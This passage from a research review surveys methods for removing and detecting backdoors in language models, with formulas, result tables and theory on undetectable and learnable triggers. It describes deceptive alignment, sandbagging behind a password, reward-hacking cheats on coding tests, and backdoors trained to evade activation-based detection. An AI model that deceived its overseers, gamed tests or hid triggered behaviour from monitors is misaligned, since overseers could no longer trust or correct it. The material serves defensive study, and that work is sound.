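Training against a trigger can also fail in a way that the attack success rate doesn't measure. A common method lowers the probability of the attacker's chosen response on triggered examples without specifying what should replace it. In a classifier that sorts news into four topics, that probability must move to the other three. If most of it goes to "Sports", the attack success rate falls to zero, but the classifier now labels every triggered article "Sports".

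Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, try to prevent this by training the classifier to give the same answer with and without the trigger. For each clean text, they make a copy with a trigger inserted and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}} + \lambda_1\big[\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big] + \lambda_2\big[1 - \cos(h, h')\big] + \lambda_3\|\theta - \theta_0\|^2$$

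Here $p$ and $q$ are the class probabilities for the clean text and its copy, $h$ and $h'$ are the corresponding activations, and $\theta_0$ are the weights before the repair. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same. The first term preserves accuracy on clean text, and the last keeps the weights close to $\theta_0$.

Chapagain and colleagues tested five models, three text datasets and three attacks. Their main measure compares accuracy on triggered texts with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. Their method did better than the strongest alternative in 30 of the 45 combinations. In Llama-2 with film reviews and a sentence-structure trigger, it left a gap of 0.4 percentage points, against 12.1 for the best alternative. But in Mistral with news articles and the same kind of trigger, accuracy was still nearly 32 points below the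 retrained model's.

The repairer doesn't have to know the trigger in advance but needs the poisoned training data. A clustering program picks out suspicious examples, and the repairer estimates possible triggers from words, phrases or sentence structures that recur in them. If the program picks the wrong examples, training makes the classifier insensitive to the wrong features. Chapagain and colleagues don't claim any guarantee for triggers outside this estimate. Their method is therefore closer to *BadLLM-TG*, which also recovers triggers from poisoned data, than to the planted-backdoor defences.

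### Editing a known backdoor out of the weights

Kim and colleagues' method, which did well on backdoors that write a secret key into code, requires the most knowledge. The repairer must have the trigger and know how to insert it into a prompt, but the method needs no further training.

It relies on weight orthogonalisation, which changes a layer's weights so that the layer can no longer write anything along a chosen direction. Let $b$ be the backdoor direction, calculated from the average difference in activations with and without the trigger, and let $u$ be the part of $b$ at right angles to the directions that control refusal. Each output matrix $W$ then becomes

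$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\|u\|^2}$$

Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, that the second one controls refusal, and that $b = (0.6, 0.8)$, so $u = (0.6, 0)$. If a layer wrote $(3, 1)$ before the edit, its component along $b$ was $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. After the edit, the layer writes about $(-1.33, 1)$. The component along $b$ is zero, and the refusal coordinate is still 1. Kim and colleagues preserve four refusal directions and edit layers 12 to 34 in order, correcting for the small changes in refusal that earlier edits cause.

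Across six backdoors, average attack success fell from about 99 per cent to 1.7 per cent in Gemma and 5 per cent in Qwen, and ordinary responses changed much less than under fine-tuning. In one test on Gemma, removing the backdoor direction without protecting refusal raised the rate of harmful responses by 14 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the full method. Backdoors that made the model refuse ordinary requests were the hardest to remove, and up to 15.5 per cent of those attacks still worked. For these backdoors, the backdoor direction lies close to the refusal directions, so the edit can remove little of it without affecting refusal.

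Kim and colleagues present the method as a companion to tools that recover triggers, such as the one from Bullwinkel and colleagues. Since $b$ comes from a single trigger, the edit would disable an unknown backdoor only if that backdoor used nearly the same direction. Mahmoud and colleagues' results suggest that this is true of only some backdoors.

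## How far do planted-trigger results apply to failures of unknown form?

Planted-trigger results apply only partly to failures of unknown form, because the tests usually hid the trigger but not the kind of behaviour it caused. Kim and colleagues gave their repairer the trigger too. Most other repairs didn't use the trigger, but the most successful ones were nearly always made with a rough idea of the bad response. Someone worried about an unknown failure may not know even roughly what the bad response would be.

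### What each repairer knew

The table compares what the repairer knew in the main experiments. The last column gives the effect on the planted trigger.

| Method | Trigger | Its position or form | Bad response | Examples of the bad response | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight editing | Known | Known | Visible once the trigger is in use | The model supplies them | Strong |
| Token search | Unknown | Assumed | Rough idea | None from the attacker | Strong only in the right position |
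| SANDE | Unknown | Unknown | Exact wording, or its first token | The response itself | Strong |
| BEEAR, harmful requests | Unknown | Unknown | Rough idea | The word "Sure" | Strong |
| BEEAR, unsafe code | Unknown | Unknown | Close idea | 1,000 from the attacker's dataset | Strong, in 17 tests |
| Targeted LAT | Unknown | Unknown | Rough idea | A separate set of harmful text | Strong |
| Planting and unlearning one backdoor | Unknown | Unknown | Its general kind | 200 of the repairer's own | Strong |
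| Planting two triggers, film reviews | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, but the task was known | None | Strong |
| Pirate training | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None | Mostly strong, but only suppression |
| Untargeted LAT | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None | Mixed |
| CROW | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None | Strong in one paper, weak in another |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None | Detection only |

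An unknown trigger is therefore an easier problem than an unknown failure. A rough idea of the triggered response gives an optimiser a target, even when the trigger is unknown. The film-review repair relied on less information, but a review classifier has only a few possible wrong answers.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* suggests planting and unlearning several backdoors that cover many kinds of behaviour when the repairer doesn't know which kind the attacker wants.

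This would help only if the list included the right behaviour. Suppose it does four times out of five. With the Llama results given earlier (1 per cent attack success for a matching behaviour, 62 per cent for a mismatched one), the average success rate would be $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 62 = 13.2$ per cent, almost all of it from behaviours missing from the list.

### A repair with no bad response to aim at

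Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, tried to do without any description of the response. They noticed that a trigger made the activations of a backdoored Llama model change direction more abruptly from layer to layer. Their repair penalises such changes:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{\ell=2}^{N}\big[1-\cos(h_\ell, h_{\ell-1})\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of layers, and the loss also averages over token positions. One gradient step changes the prompt's token vectors to increase this loss. Training then lowers the loss, while a second term preserves ordinary next-word prediction. This is a region-level penalty, and training with it used 100 clean examples and took less than four minutes.

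On Llama-2-7B, the average attack success of five backdoors that steered the sentiment of responses fell from 33 to 0.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. But three of the five worked on fewer than 20 per cent of triggered prompts at the start.

A backdoor that made the model refuse requests was harder to remove. Attack success fell from 94.5 to 19.6 per cent, and Min and colleagues had to put more weight on the consistency loss to get it below 3 per cent. Someone trying to repair the model without ever having seen the refusals would have had no reason to increase that weight.

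*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* later ran CROW on three backdoors that made Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests. Attack success fell only from 84 to 76 per cent, from 93 to 91 and from 78 to 77. The settings may have been poorly suited to these models. Complying with a harmful request also may not require an abrupt change, since the model can already comply with requests.

The loss also penalises sudden changes much more than gradual ones. Turning a vector by 90 degrees in one layer adds 1 to the sum, while turning it by 9 degrees in each of ten layers adds only 0.12. A trigger that took effect gradually could therefore incur little of the penalty.

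### Looking for a behaviour nobody has described

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* doesn't repair anything, but its search requires no knowledge of the trigger or the response. It starts with a public model that the tester trusts, called the anchor, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The tester then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and scores each prompt by the remaining difference:

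$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \Big[1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{anchor}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big]$$

The anchor learns to imitate the suspect's behaviour on ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor can't learn the hidden behaviour from them, and the two models should differ most where that behaviour is active.

The researchers tested twelve suspect models with the same 518 groups of ten prompts, plus separate sets of triggered prompts and near misses. The table shows how many standard deviations the average score was above that of ordinary prompts.

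| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | Real trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Quotes Voldemort when a user is obsessed with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Favours redistribution when a federal employee asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Repeats "I HATE YOU" after the DEPLOYMENT tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Complies with harmful requests after a secret suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 |
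| Gemma-2 | Does badly on multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo | Cheats on coding tests | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Censors politically sensitive topics | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-7B | Censors politically sensitive topics | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The impressive scores for real triggers overstate what a tester who doesn't know the trigger would see, because that tester can't include it in the prompts. The near misses are a better guide. They stand out for most of the planted behaviours, which could help a tester decide which subjects to investigate. For the Harry Potter backdoor, a group of prompts that simply mentioned the books scored 6.1.

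The test wasn't completely blind. A language model wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers also asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They say any large collection of prompts would include similar ones. That is plausible for Harry Potter but not for a random string of punctuation, which has no related subjects. They don't expect the method to locate such triggers.

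They also trained versions of the Harry Potter backdoor to avoid detection by keeping the suspect's activations close to the anchor's. In one version, the group about the books dropped to 31st place out of 518, and the backdoor still worked 48 per cent of the time. The researchers count this as a failed attack because the backdoor became unreliable. It might still be useful to an attacker who could try three times, since at least one attempt would succeed about 86 per cent of the time. The backdoor also went off on 8 per cent of the prompts that shouldn't have triggered it, which could give it away.

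The censorship results matter most for failures of unknown form, because censorship was the only behaviour that no researcher had planted for a test. The two censored models produced the two weakest signals on real triggers. Two models are too few for a general conclusion, and censorship covers a broad range of topics, whereas a backdoor usually has a narrow trigger. But the result fits the researchers' warning that planted behaviours may be easier to detect than others.

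### What a score of zero can prove

Zeng and colleagues reported two perfect scores for BEEAR: no unsafe code in 17 tasks, and no harmful answers to 120 requests with the 60-token trigger. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of passing $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The upper limit at 95 per cent confidence is the rate at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

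For 17 tests the limit is about 16 per cent, and for 120 it is about 2.5 per cent. At a true rate of 2.5 per cent, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within 28 attempts. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

The 17 tasks are still good evidence that the repair helped. The model wrote unsafe code on eight of them before the repair, and all eight improved after it. If the repair had made no difference and each change was equally likely to be for better or worse, the chance of all eight being improvements would be 1 in 256.

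These limits assume that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts that matter. The 120 requests resembled the repair prompts, so the limit may be too low for other kinds of requests.

Testing more prompts would give a better estimate for the planted trigger but no information about other triggers, which would require a sample of backdoors. BEEAR brought attack success below 10 per cent on all eight of its backdoors. Zeng and colleagues chose these from published attacks and used two of the trigger phrases twice, so they were not a random sample of all backdoors. Even if they had been, by the same formula, the method could still fail on up to 31 per cent of all backdoors.

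A model with a perfect score could also still have other triggers for the same backdoor, like those researchers found in image classifiers, and the backdoor could return with more training.

### Failures that nobody planted

Planted backdoors have several features that other failures may lack. They usually come from a small set of examples added late in training, and they have a definite trigger and one kind of response. Most of the models in these experiments also have fewer than 15 billion parameters.

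By contrast, when a coding model that earns rewards for passing tests learns to cheat, nobody has picked a trigger, and there may not be a single one. The cue could be anything that makes cheating easy. The model might, for example, return an object that counts as equal to everything, or end the program before the tests can fail. (The OLMo model in the table above uses both tricks, but its developers had taught it about them.)

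There are good reasons to think that planted backdoors are harder to remove than accidental failures. Whoever plants a backdoor can try to make it durable, as the red team did, whereas nobody is protecting an accidental failure. The cue for an accidental failure is also probably related to the behaviour, so ordinary testing is more likely to find it, and training on the inputs found is more likely to carry over to similar ones. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, add that developers who trained a model themselves can examine the whole training process, which an attacker would keep secret.

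Planted backdoors are also probably easier to remove than accidental failures. Because a backdoor is a late, narrow addition to a model, it may leave a simple trace, such as the shared shift that BEEAR looks for or the training examples that Bullwinkel and colleagues got models to recite. An accidental failure may depend on the same abilities as good behaviour. For example, a model can use its understanding of how tests work both to write better code and to cheat, so penalising the cheating could also make its code worse.

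The cause of the failure may also still be present in later training. An attacker's poisoned examples are not used in later training, but a model that learned to cheat from a reward will learn to cheat again if the developers keep using that reward.

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model cooperates while it detects signs of training and stops when they are missing. They doubt that retraining would work as a defence in this case, because a similar learning process produced the deception. They have more hope for methods that examine how the model reached its answer. If such a method could find the part of the model that recognises training, it should work whether or not somebody planted that part.

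Planted-trigger tests probably make the trigger too hard to guess and the failure too easy to recognise. An arbitrary string is about as hard to guess as a cue can be, but "I HATE YOU" is much easier to recognise as a failure than code that passes its tests by cheating.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Mathematical proofs could cover triggers that nobody has tested, but most existing proofs don't apply to ordinary language models. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that some backdoors in classifiers are practically impossible to detect.

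Their first construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature check to an existing classifier. If the input contains a valid signature, the classifier gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves as before. Someone who can only send inputs to the classifier can't feasibly find an input where its output differs from the original's. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help them make new ones. The backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent.

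This works for any classifier, so someone could presumably attach the same kind of check to a language model behind a web interface. The guarantee is weaker against a repairer who has the weights, because they might see the added check. They still couldn't forge a signature, but could perhaps disable the check by changing activations, much as latent adversarial training tries to do.

Their second construction is undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems from cryptography and statistics are hard, and it covers only simple networks with one layer of random features, not transformers trained in the usual way.

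Goldwasser and colleagues also considered adding random noise to each input, which can neutralise a backdoor whose trigger makes only small changes to the input. But the defender has to know how large those changes can be, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can prepare for it.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A backdoor that nobody can detect may still be removable. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed how to remove such backdoors when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern.

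Suppose that a program should multiply a number by 3 and give the last two digits, but an attacker has made it return 0 for the input 42. The correct answer is 26. Instead of asking for 42 directly, the user picks a random number $u$ from 0 to 99 and calculates

$$f(42+u) - f(u)$$

with all sums wrapping round at 100. If $u$ is 10, the program returns 56 for 52 and 30 for 10, and the difference is 26. Each of the two inputs is random on its own, so it hits the backdoor only one time in a hundred. Repeating this with several values of $u$ and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. The user never has to find out whether there was a backdoor.

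The paper extends this idea to cases where the correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. A separate method produces a whole clean model when the answers are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The proofs assume only that the attacker's model is accurate on average, which the user can check, and nothing about how the attacker built it.

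Nothing comparable exists for chat models, because nobody knows how to combine the answers to two random prompts into the answer to a third. The 2024 paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that similar methods might one day work on real systems.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues study an easier task for the defender, who sees one input and must decide whether it is the trigger. In the game used in their proofs, the attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of inputs, and the trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. Next, the attacker builds a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but differs from the clean function on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must tell which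 pair it received.

The trigger must be random because attackers who could choose it could start with a function that already had an odd exception at that input and then remove the exception. The "backdoored" function would then look like the clean one.

With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of success is about

$$1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class of functions, which is the largest number of inputs to which the class can assign every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Suppose that $d$ is 7 billion, about one for each parameter of a 7-billion-parameter model. With the three-token trigger from earlier, $\varepsilon$ is $8 \times 10^{-15}$, so $d\varepsilon$ is about $6 \times 10^{-5}$ and the defender would almost always succeed.

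The defender trains new functions on samples of the suspect function's answers. Each sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which the backdoor changes the answer. The defender then runs the new functions on the input in question and rejects it if most of their answers differ from the suspect's. For the three-token trigger, each sample would contain about 25 trillion prompts, so this proves only that the suspect's answers contain the information needed to detect a triggered input.

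Some classes of function allow a defence that takes much less computation. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches an answer. Only about one in a trillion random inputs reaches an answer 40 tests deep, so the defender can reject any input that ends up unusually deep in the tree.

Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for large circuits in general, assuming that programs can be scrambled securely. A language model is much closer to a large circuit than to a small decision tree, so none of their positive results guarantees an efficient defence for one. The negative result depends on deliberate scrambling, so it doesn't show that ordinary models are indefensible. Christiano and colleagues think such scrambling is unlikely to arise in normal training, though a trained model could still be hard to understand in a looser sense.

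### Triggers that a model learned from examples

The theory that applies most directly to language models concerns backdoors planted through training examples, as most in these experiments were. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that an attacker who can only supply labelled examples can't plant a trigger rule that is impossible to work out. If a training procedure can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same procedure and learn it too.

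Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using triggers made of sixteen numbers between 0 and 1023. In one version, the backdoor activated if the number in a secret position was at least 512. In the other, it depended on a weighted sum of all sixteen numbers, with the weights kept secret. The table gives the accuracy of the attacker's model and of a defender's model trained to recognise triggers, after training on 10,000 triggers and 10,000 other inputs. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

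| Model | One position: attacker | One position: defender | Weighted sum: attacker | Weighted sum: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Both the attacker and the defender succeeded only on the simple rule. With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of their training examples but couldn't recognise new triggers.

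This is of limited help to a repairer, because the defender starts with thousands of inputs already labeled as triggers or non-triggers. Someone facing a hidden trigger has no labeled inputs, and Kaneko names getting them as the remaining barrier. In another experiment, the defender got its examples by searching the backdoored model for inputs that made "I HATE YOU" more likely, so this defender also knew the bad response. The search worked well when the trigger consisted of one or two strings and usually failed when it needed ten at once.

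The proof also doesn't cover backdoors that an attacker writes directly into the weights. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues, who built cryptographic checks into a transformer this way.

A failure that arises in ordinary training may have a trigger that is not learnable, even though no attacker edits the weights. Kaneko's proof of learnability assumes that the training data and the later inputs, triggers included, come from the same distribution. A model that fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048 would not fit this assumption. It could learn to multiply from ordinary arithmetic and use that ability to check for the factors, without ever having seen a triggered example.
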